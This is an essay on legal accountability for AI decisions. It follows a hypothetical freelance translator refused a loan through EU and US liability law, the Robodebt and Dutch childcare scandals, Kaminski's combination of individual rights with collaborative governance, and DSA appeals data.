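In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive because it considered national rules requiring victims to prove fault badly suited to AI. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's carelessness had caused the AI's output, so victims would not have had to trace the connection through the software.

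In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have helped the translator obtain evidence from the software firm. She still might not have won damages, because she would have had to prove a fault and a loss, and many countries restrict claims for purely financial harm.

The EU has replaced its Product Liability Directive, and the new version applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can order disclosure of evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which could include a model provider.

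The directive is a considerable improvement for someone injured by a chatbot's bad medical advice, but it does nothing for someone refused a loan. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. One of its recitals states that purely economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability.

That leaves the GDPR, which lets people claim damages, even for distress, from a controller or processor that has broken it. If the bank never told the translator about the automated decision or ignored her challenge, and she lost the deposit on a flat as a result, she might win damages. If the bank reviewed the decision honestly but a week too late to save the deposit, she would probably have no claim.

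Fines do not help her directly either. Under the European Union's amended rules, the fines the AI Office collects from makers of AI systems go into the EU budget. Companies do have an indirect incentive to compensate people, because an authority fining a company over an AI system must consider what the company did to reduce the harm to those affected. The separate list of factors for fining model providers includes the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and any commitments the provider has made, but does not mention efforts to reduce harm.

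Consumer organisations can act for many people together. Under the EU's Representative Actions Directive, an approved organisation can ask a court to stop a company's breach of certain EU laws or to order redress. The AI Act has been one of those laws since 27 July 2026. An organisation can seek an injunction without individual victims coming forward, so this may be the most promising private way to challenge a systemic fault.

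It also has limits. The organisation can win money for people only if some other law entitles them to it. A model provider could argue that it sells to businesses and has not harmed consumers itself. The translator counts as a consumer only if she wanted the loan for private purposes, such as buying a home, and not for her translation business.

### Who can sue in the United States

The two best-known state laws on frontier models leave enforcement to the state. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. Only the attorney general can sue for its civil penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. Members of the public can report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and employees who face retaliation for raising safety concerns can sue. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025,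 also relies on the attorney general for enforcement and creates no private right of action.

Both laws target catastrophes, where public enforcement makes more sense than it does in lending. After an attack with a biological weapon, a state would be the right party to prove which safety rule the developer had broken, and victims keep whatever claims they have under ordinary law. An American in the translator's position would rely on older laws such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. That act requires a lender that refuses credit to give its specific reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them, and it lets people sue over discrimination. Like Article 22, though, it mainly concerns the lender.

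State attorneys general can also sue AI companies even without a law specific to AI. Tech Policy Press reported that eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states.

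OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits, and families went to court before the states did. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company in California and quoted his conversations with ChatGPT in their complaint. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. The family's suit put detailed evidence in public more than a year before the eight states sued, though the timing does not prove that it led to the later events.

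### Police patrols and fire alarms

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz explained in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) why a public authority might want such suits. Scholars had accused Congress of neglecting its duty to supervise federal agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that Congress was supervising the agencies in a different way.

In police-patrol oversight, legislators examine a sample of an agency's work to look for violations. They spend much of their time on work that turns out to be fine, and they miss violations outside the sample. In fire-alarm oversight, legislators set up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions, accuse it of violations and seek a remedy, and legislators step in when somebody complains. The people affected do much of the searching and bear part of the cost.

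Complaints also help to settle what a vague law means. Legislators often state their goals so loosely that nobody can tell whether an agency has violated them until a real case comes up. The term "systemic risk" in the AI Act is similarly vague. A complaint about the translator's refusal would make officials decide whether misreading freelancers' income can count as a systemic risk, a question they might never reach by reading Model Reports.

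The AI Office's requests to more than 30 companies in August were a patrol, in which a regulator looks for problems without waiting for complaints. Patrols work better when nobody can notice the danger from outside, for example when a provider has protected its weights poorly, because complaints made only after a catastrophe would come too late to help. But a person who is refused a loan knows about the refusal, even if she can't see its cause, and removing her right to challenge it deprives the AI Office of information it could get for free.

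Oversight that relies on individual complaints is also biased toward people who know that something is wrong and have the means to say so. Two government benefit scandals show how much this bias matters.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

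Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Robodebt averaged the year's A$13,000 into A$500 for every fortnight, including the ones on benefits, so the student appeared to have hidden income and to owe money. Anyone who disagreed had to find payslips that were often years old. The translator has the opposite problem, because her lender's tool treats gaps between payments as unemployment.

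Individual challenges exposed the fault early. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professer who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. He ruled the same way in other cases that year. The government followed the rulings in those cases but kept the scheme running. It did not appeal to a higher level, where decisions were public. The tribunal did not publish rulings like Carney's, so other people with the same kind of debt never learned of them.

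Oversight by the Commonwealth Ombudsman did no better. The Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and recommended clearer letters and better support, but did not find the scheme unlawful. A Royal Commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman about legal advice from 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law. The advice was correct, and the government had it before launching the scheme but went ahead anyway.

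The scheme ended because of two test cases that Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, brought in the Federal Court in 2019. After Madeleine Masterton sued, the government cancelled her debt, so the court no longer had a reason to rule. In Deanna Amato's case, the government conceded in November 2019 that her debt was unlawful. By then it had announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone. A class action followed, and the judge who approved its settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The government refunded what they had paid, added A$112 million in the settlement, and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

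The right to challenge exposed the scheme, but more than two years after the first correct ruling. The delay came more from the government's freedom to settle each complaint quietly than from a shortage of complaints. Article 22 does not stop a bank from settling the translator's complaint the same way.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, individual appeals failed for longer. For more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud or made them repay the whole allowance, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. The authority partly automated its choice of which applications to check, and Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a risk-scoring model that used nationality as a factor. An official checked the highest-scoring applications,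 but the system gave no reason for the scores.

Many parents appealed, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, held for years that the law required full repayment even for small errors. An appeal could therefore follow every procedure correctly and still have no chance of success. The court abandoned this interpretation in October 2019 and later acknowledged that it had kept it too long. The tax authority also withheld relevant documents from parents and courts, so some judges ruled on incomplete files.

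The pattern came to light partly because one lawyer, Eva González Pérez, represented many parents who had used the same childminding agency. No single file proved much, but together they suggested that the authority had targeted the whole group. The National Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the authority had treated 232 families unfairly. Journalists and a few members of parliament kept pursuing the affair, and the government resigned in January 2021.

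The Dutch case is harder for defenders of individual review because the independent forum was partly at fault. But supervision alone would not necessarily have served the parents better. The Ombudsman could make recommendations but not issue orders, and data protection officials found the unlawful use of nationality only after the scandal had broken. The lawyer, and later the journalists, worked from the parents' files.

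Neither scandal involved a general-purpose model. In both countries, the body that received the complaints also controlled the system and could have stopped it. The translator's bank can't retrain the model, so complaints to the bank would probably expose a model provider even more slowly.

### What risk regulation leaves out

In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Kaminski observed that lawmakers in the US and the EU had largely chosen to treat the harms of AI as risks to be assessed in advance and reduced. She argued that this choice itself has consequences, regardless of the quality of any particular law.

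Risk regulators usually assume that people will use a technology and try to make it safe enough. They pay less attention to whether a bank should let a model judge borrowers at all. Their methods also work best on harms they can count. They can measure the gap between the refusal rates of freelancers and employees, but not what it means to the translator that nobody would listen to her. They can also present political choices, such as how large a gap is acceptable, as technical ones.

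Kaminski argues that risk regulation normally has no mechanism for compensating people who have already been harmed. In the form that governments use for AI, it also lacks the feedback that lawsuits provide, where companies learn from each claim about something they failed to foresee. This is close to McCubbins and Schwartz's argument, though they start from the legislature rather than the victim.

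One objection is that an individual right to review protects few people if few can use it. If 4% of those wronged contest their refusals, a defender of the right has to explain how it helps the other 96%. If Mashaw was right that hearings suit confident and well-informed people, review may also do the most for those who need it least. Robodebt supports this objection, because hundreds of thousands of people received unlawful demands and many of them simply paid.

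This is a valid criticism of relying on review alone, but abolishing review would also hurt people who benefit from other people's complaints. Amato's case concerned a debt of less than A$3,000, yet the concession she won undermined the government's claims against everyone else.

A right that corrects few errors can also be good at revealing them. Suppose a model misreads 1,000 freelancers in a year and each of them, independently, has a 0.3% chance of complaining. Review then corrects about three refusals at most. But the chance that at least one person complains is:

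1 − 0.997^1000 ≈ 95%

But nobody may suspect a pattern until the same organization receives two complaints. If the 1,000 freelancers are spread evenly over 20 banks, and each bank sees only its own complaints, there is about an 18% chance that at least one bank receives two or more. If all the complaints go to a single office, the chance is about 80%. The AI Office would be the natural place to collect them, but its public form excludes complaints about models.

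## Combining individual rights with collaborative governance

In *Binary Governance*, Kaminski argued that the law needs both individual rights and systemic supervision, and that supervision is likely to fail if the public has no part in it. The article is about the GDPR and predates the AI Act, so applying its argument to a model provider takes some extra steps.

### The argument, premise by premise

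1. People want to regulate algorithmic decisions for dignitary, justificatory and instrumental reasons.
2. Only individual rights can fully meet the dignitary and justificatory ones.
3. Preventing error and bias across a whole system takes systemic regulation.
4. Systemic regulation should draw on what companies know and change how they make decisions, which requires public authorities and companies to work together.
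5. That collaboration fails unless the public and the people affected can hold it to account.

From these premises Kaminski concludes that the law should combine individual due process rights with collaborative governance.

The argument depends heavily on its second premise. One concern about dignity, which Kaminski calls largely European, is that letting a machine decide about people treats them as objects. Another is that the machine judges them by category, as when a tool marks the translator down because gaps in income often mean unemployment. A third concern is autonomy, since secret profiling can narrow the choices people see and make them easier to manipulate. An audit showing that the model is right on average would not resolve any of these concerns.

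One argument for justification is that rules leave out circumstances that may matter. Kaminski gives the example of a driver who speeds on the way to a hospital. A human can decide that the hospital matters, but a machine that measures only speed cannot take it into account.

Gillis and Simons give a reason to doubt that individuals must receive the justification themselves. They argue that in a democracy a company can owe an explanation of its conduct to citizens or to their representatives, as when Facebook had to justify its content moderation to Congress. On this view, the AI Office could question a model provider on the translator's behalf. But the Office could not judge the bank's reasons for refusing her in particular without examining her file, so the premise still holds if "fully" is read strictly.

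### How the GDPR shares the work of regulation

In collaborative governance, public authorities and private companies jointly write, apply and check the rules. Typically the law sets broad goals, companies work out how to meet them, and a regulator reviews the result and keeps the power to punish. It is usually contrasted with command-and-control regulation, in which the state issues detailed orders and penalises those who disobey.

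Bronstein (2022), in *Prioritising Command-and-Control Over Collaborative Governance*, explains why data protection law relies so heavily on companies. Research suggests that penalties deter people on a large scale only if people think they are very likely to be caught, and few democracies would pay for the inspection this requires. Regulators also know less about the technology than companies do.

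The GDPR's main collaborative tool is the impact assessment. Before using the lending tool, the translator's bank must describe how it will process people's data, explain why this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to applicants and choose safeguards. If a high risk remains, the bank must consult the data protection authority before using the tool.

Codes of conduct are written for an industry. A banking association could draft a code on automated lending and submit it to the authority for approval, and an accredited body would then monitor the banks that joined. Certification covers a particular use of data, which an accredited body or the authority checks against approved criteria before issuing a certificate valid for up to three years. Neither a code nor a certificate excuses a bank that breaks the law, but the authority must consider both when it sets a fine.

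South Africa's data protection act gives people remedies against automated decisions similar to those in the GDPR, but it does not include impact assessments or certification, and it requires organisations to seek prior approval for many kinds of processing. Bronstein calls the lack of impact assessments and certification a missed opportunity and doubts that the regulator can cope with the approvals. That doubt is a forecast based on other regulators' difficulties, and nobody has yet measured whether applicants fare better under the South African act or the GDPR.

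### The people missing from the collaboration

An impact assessment should be a conversation between a company, a regulator and outsiders such as affected people or civil society groups. Kaminski found that under the GDPR companies largely use the assessment internally, or at most discuss it with regulators. The regulation requires companies to seek affected people's views only "where appropriate", and does not require them to publish the assessment. In *Automated Decision-Making*, a presentation to California's privacy regulator, Kaminski (2022) called the resulting regime "very regulator-centric" and said it lacked "voices in, voices out".

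*Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* (Kaminski and Malgieri, 2025) adds that official guidelines suggest a simple survey could satisfy the duty to consult. The AI Act goes little further. When the bank eventually has to assess its tool's effects on fundamental rights, it can choose whether to involve representatives of the people affected. *Participatory AI* (2025) calls the participatory elements in EU law "embryonic".

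Leaving these people out makes the assessment worse, because a freelancers' association would think of irregular pay long before most bank managers would. It also leaves nobody to watch the collaboration between the company and the regulator. Outsiders need to see how the two agreed on which risks are acceptable, as well as how the algorithm behaves. In the Jotwell review, Kaminski had already warned that without some public oversight, the GDPR's system of assessments, codes and certificates might be captured by the companies it governs.

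This is why Kaminski gives individual rights a second function. Besides serving the person who uses them, they are one of the few ways outsiders can get information about a system that companies and regulators otherwise discuss in private. Campaign groups and journalists can combine individual disclosures into an account of the whole system, and they may also obtain some impact assessments through freedom of information laws.

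Suppose a freelancers' association asks 200 members who were refused loans to request explanations, and 60 of the replies mention gaps between payments. The association now has evidence of a pattern that no single member could have seen. Kaminski expects this work to be slow and expensive and to need a lot of coordination. But if her view of individual rights is correct, abolishing the individual right would also weaken systemic oversight.

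The argument has a practical gap when extended to model providers, because the 60 replies come from banks and Article 22 does not require a bank to name the general-purpose model inside its lending tool. The association could show that several banks treat freelancers badly without learning that the same model was responsible.

### When the two halves conflict

Kaminski expects individual rights and systemic governance to complement each other at times and be in tension at others. The lending case suggests where those tensions might arise.

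Collaboration works better when companies are candid. A provider may be more willing to tell the AI Office about a fault if it knows the translator's lawyer will never see what it said. But the translator's right to reasons depends on disclosure. Kaminski and Malgieri warn that giving information only to technical experts bound by confidentiality can strengthen expert oversight at the expense of the people affected.

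Correcting individual cases can also hide a systemic fault. If loan officers reverse many of the refusals that freelancers contest, the gap between freelancers and other applicants in the bank's final approval figures narrows, and the tool looks fairer than it is. The bank can avoid this by recording the tool's original result separately from the final decision, and an auditor would need to ask for both.

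### Explanations drawn from impact assessments

Impact assessments can connect individual rights with collaborative governance. Kaminski and Malgieri (2019), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, propose that companies use these assessments, which they must carry out anyway, to produce "multi-layered explanations" of their systems. A related paper, *Multi-layered explanations from algorithmic impact assessments in the GDPR*, describes layers that include general information about the algorithm, explanations about groups and a legal justification.

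The translator would learn from the general layer that the tool reads bank statements and estimates how stable a person's income is. The group layer might show the gap between the tool's refusal rates for freelancers and salaried applicants. In the legal justification, the bank would have to argue that using the tool was lawful and fair despite that gap. Together with an explanation of her own refusal, this information would give her much more to use in challenging the decision.

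The group layer is the most valuable addition because it supplies the comparison that Edwards and Veale found missing from individual explanations. Applicants could also check assessments more easily by comparing the published explanation with what happened to them. The paper on layers treats explanation as a circular process, so a bank that learned of the misreading through complaints would revise its assessment. Later applicants would then get a better explanation.

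But a bank that never compared freelancers with employees has no group-level information to disclose, and it may know little about how the provider trained the model. An explanation also cannot replace the rest of the procedure. Mike (2026) concludes that disclosure technology is necessary for contesting decisions under Article 22, but is not enough without genuine human oversight, a right to challenge and impact assessments.

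### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for model providers is the main example of collaborative governance further up the supply chain. Legislators added general-purpose AI late in the negotiations on the AI Act, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes. They left the provisions on it rather vague, so the Code's drafters had a lot to settle.

The AI Office invited organisations to take part in July 2024 and held the opening meeting on 30 September with nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Commission. It divided the work among four groups and appointed independent experts, 13 by IAPP's count, to lead them. The experts wrote successive drafts, and companies, campaigners, academics and others commented on them.

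Model providers had more opportunities than most to contribute to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. They had their own workshop before the first draft (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*). Members of the working groups could then question the chairs, speak at meetings and answer polls. The chairs also received 354 written comments on the first draft (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*). More workshops for providers and for member states were to follow the third draft, and the chairs planned to invite civil society organisations as well (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*).

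Separate workshops are defensible because providers know things about their models that nobody else does. But taking part in the drafting also required staff. *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, by the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes how the organisation joined the plenary sessions, contributed to all four working groups and commented in writing on several drafts. A small association of freelance translators could hardly have done that much work for ten months.

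Providers also had leverage that campaigners lacked, because the Code is voluntary and needed their signatures. A company that disliked the text could refuse to sign, as Meta did. Civil society groups could object publicly and appeal to the politicians who had negotiated the Act. This pressure had some effect, since the drafters partly restored the provisions on discrimination after making them optional.

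IAPP reported that industry groups considered the Code too restrictive, while civil society thought the drafters deferred too much to technology companies. Complaints from both sides do not prove that the drafters found the right balance. *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that industry shaped the Code "to a significant extent" and stresses how much discretion providers keep in interpreting their duties.

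By Kaminski's standard, the drafting of the Code was more open than an ordinary impact assessment, since outsiders could at least see drafts and respond. Now that the Code is in force, the exchange is again mostly between the provider and the AI Office. Kaminski and Malgieri describe a similar danger in the technical standards that will eventually give companies a presumption of compliance with the Act. If a standard makes consultation voluntary or reduces it to a procedure, a community's objection to a system may never reach an enforcement case, and lawmakers may never learn from it.

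### Appeals and risk duties on online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) combines individual appeals with systemic duties on a large scale. Under Article 20, people can complain to an online platform free of charge for at least six months after it removes their post, suspends their account or rejects their report about someone else's content. The platform can't decide the complaint using software alone. Article 21 lets people take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national authority, either after a failed complaint or instead of complaining. The platform normally pays the body's fee, but the body's decision is not binding.

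Articles 34 and 35 deal with whole systems and apply only to the largest services. Each year, the companies that run these services must assess the systemic risks from how they work, including risks to fundamental rights, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. The assessment must consider how content moderation contributes to the risks. Outside auditors then check the work.

In early 2026 the European Commission reported that users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since 2024, and that platforms had reversed almost 50 million of them, or 30%. The independent bodies handle far fewer cases. In the first half of 2025 they reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

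People with good cases are more likely to appeal, so these figures, like those for the US veterans' appeals, are not error rates for all decisions. A platform may also reverse a decision because checking it properly would cost more than reversing it. Figures from the independent bodies need similar care. Users won more than three-quarters of the first 1,500 or so decisions at Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest of these bodies, but these included default decisions in which the platform had not supplied the disputed content.

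Still, 50 million reversals are hard to reconcile with the idea that appeals are only a ritual. They rebut part of Douek's criticism of "accountability theatre", but not the part about whether appeals change the system's design.

Individual appeals could help a platform find wider faults in its moderation. Suppose a platform reverses 30% of appealed removals overall but 60% of those in Maltese. The difference suggests that either its filter or its first reviewers handle Maltese badly, and checking a random sample of Maltese removals would help it find out which. It could then record the fault in its yearly risk assessment and, if the filter is at fault, retrain it.

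The DSA makes platforms publish figures on complaints and reversals, but Articles 34 and 35 do not expressly require them to use those figures in the risk assessment. There is little public evidence that they do. A platform can list its appeals process as a safeguard without analysing which decisions it keeps reversing. Auditors have also made many negative findings on how promptly platforms tell people about decisions, which suggests that some potential appeals never begin.

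The DSA has a major advantage over the lending case because the same company usually receives the complaints, runs the filter and answers for the systemic risk. In the translator's case, these roles are divided among a bank, a software firm and a model provider. The DSA sometimes separates them too. As a search engine, ChatGPT has the systemic-risk duties, but the complaint and dispute-settlement rules in Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms.

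### Does shared regulation become symbolic?

The sociologist Lauren Edelman spent decades studying how American employers responded to civil rights law. The law banned discrimination without specifying what a fair employer had to do, so companies created equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued that companies in effect helped define what the law required of them, because judges gradually came to treat these measures as evidence of fairness, often without asking whether they worked.

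Edelman and Shauhin Talesh extended the warning to collaborative regulation in general. According to Bronstein, they argue that businesses have used their position as regulatory partners to influence how they will be governed, with particularly bad results in the 2008 financial crisis.

Ari Waldman, a law professor, applied Edelman's theory to privacy in a 2020 article, *Privacy Law's False Promise*. Waldman described privacy work inside companies as dominated by checklists, training records and paper trails that lawyers designed to reduce the company's risk. Companies also buy compliance software built around its makers' own reading of the law. An impact assessment could easily become one more form, with the bank noting that it had "considered bias" and the regulator seeing a complete file.

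Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), after interviewing privacy officers in the US and Europe. They found that broad legal duties, combined with active regulators and public pressure, could give these officers real influence over product design. The two accounts may describe different companies, or different levels of a company, since a chief privacy officer can have the chief executive's attention while engineers see only a checklist. Interviews with people whose job is privacy may also make it look more important than it is.

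Defenders of collaborative governance can add that the alternatives are vulnerable too. A licence can certify only paperwork, and detailed orders work only if somebody inspects. Kaminski responds by proposing to involve outsiders, because a company finds it harder to present a policy as proof of results when affected people can produce contrary evidence.

But Edelman's examples of symbolic structures include grievance procedures, a form of individual review. A bank could offer the translator a "human review" in which officers confirm 99 of every 100 refusals after glancing at the score. Adding individual rights to systemic regulation does not prevent symbolic compliance if both are symbolic. A regulator would have to look at results, such as how often reviewers reverse decisions, whether they reverse test cases that contain a planted error, and whether the same error returns the next year.

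### An illustration: one complaint's path to the provider and back

The following example is invented, and no current law requires all of it. Suppose 20 banks use the software firm's lending tool. Each decides 10,000 applications a year, including 1,500 from freelancers. The tool refuses 20% of freelancers when it should refuse 12%, so each bank wrongly refuses about 120 of them. If 4% of those contest the decision, each bank receives about five complaints a year, and the translator's is one of them.

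| Link | What should happen | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Translator to bank | She contests the refusal, and a loan officer reverses it and records why | She does not complain, or the officer records only "approved" |
| Bank to software firm | The bank reports its reversals and the reasons for them | The bank sees five unrelated cases, or prefers to settle them quietly |
| Software firm to model provider | The firm reproduces the error and reports it | The firm blames its own instructions, or fears for its relationship with the provider or its customers |
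| Model provider to AI Office | The provider repairs the model and reports the fault and the repair | The provider decides that the fault is not a systemic risk and reports nothing |
| AI Office back to applicants | The AI Office alerts other authorities, and banks re-examine old refusals | No authority orders a re-examination, or the banks have deleted the files |

At the first link, the translator needs evidence as well as an explanation. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions and found that challengers who got at least some evidence of how the system behaved succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases, compared with one of 11 for those who got none. This does not show that access causes success, because the difference probably depends a lot on which cases reach court, and one researcher did all the coding. Stewart proposes a right to test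 a decision with altered inputs, which would let the translator insist on a rerun with monthly payments without seeing inside the model.

The complaint is most likely to stop at the bank. Kaminski and Malgieri suggest that regulators could set a level of challenges that triggers a new risk assessment and a notice to the regulator, and that a very large number of challenges could lead to a recall. Choosing the level is difficult. Five complaints are 0.05% of the bank's decisions, so they would not set off a 1% trigger. A better trigger might compare a group's share of reversals with its share of applicants. Kaminski and Malgieri also caution that a low number of complaints does not mean a system is sound.

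If all 20 banks reported to the software firm, it would see about 100 complaints instead of five. The firm could then test the tool on invented statements, as an inspector would, and run the same statements through another model to help determine whether its own instructions caused the fault. The banks would need to send only complaint counts and reasons, not customer records. The AI Act's postponed high-risk rules will require deployers to monitor their systems and pass relevant information to the provider, though the rules may not apply to tools already on sale.

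The model provider would run its own tests, retrain the model, and check that the new version did not misread anyone else's income. If the provider told the AI Office, officials could ask which other products read bank statements, such as software that screens tenants. The provider could also fix the fault in a routine update without telling anyone, which would help future applicants but leave the banks unaware that they had old refusals to reconsider.

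Returning the repaired tool to the banks would most help people who never complained. The 20 banks would use it to recheck the applications of the 6,000 freelancers refused that year, and would invite those it now approved, perhaps 2,400 people, to have their applications reconsidered. Some would have lost the flat or the contract they needed the money for, and a new decision would not compensate them.

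Even fairly reliable links make an unreliable chain. If each of the five works 70% of the time, independently of the others, the whole path works about 17% of the time:

0.7^5 ≈ 0.17

If each link works 90% of the time, the whole route works about 59% of the time. Adding a second route helps more than slightly improving one link. If the freelancers' association could take its members' explanations straight to the AI Office, and this succeeded 30% of the time, the chance that at least one route works would rise from 17% to about 42%, assuming the two are independent. They are not entirely independent, because both routes depend on members asking for explanations and banks giving honest ones.
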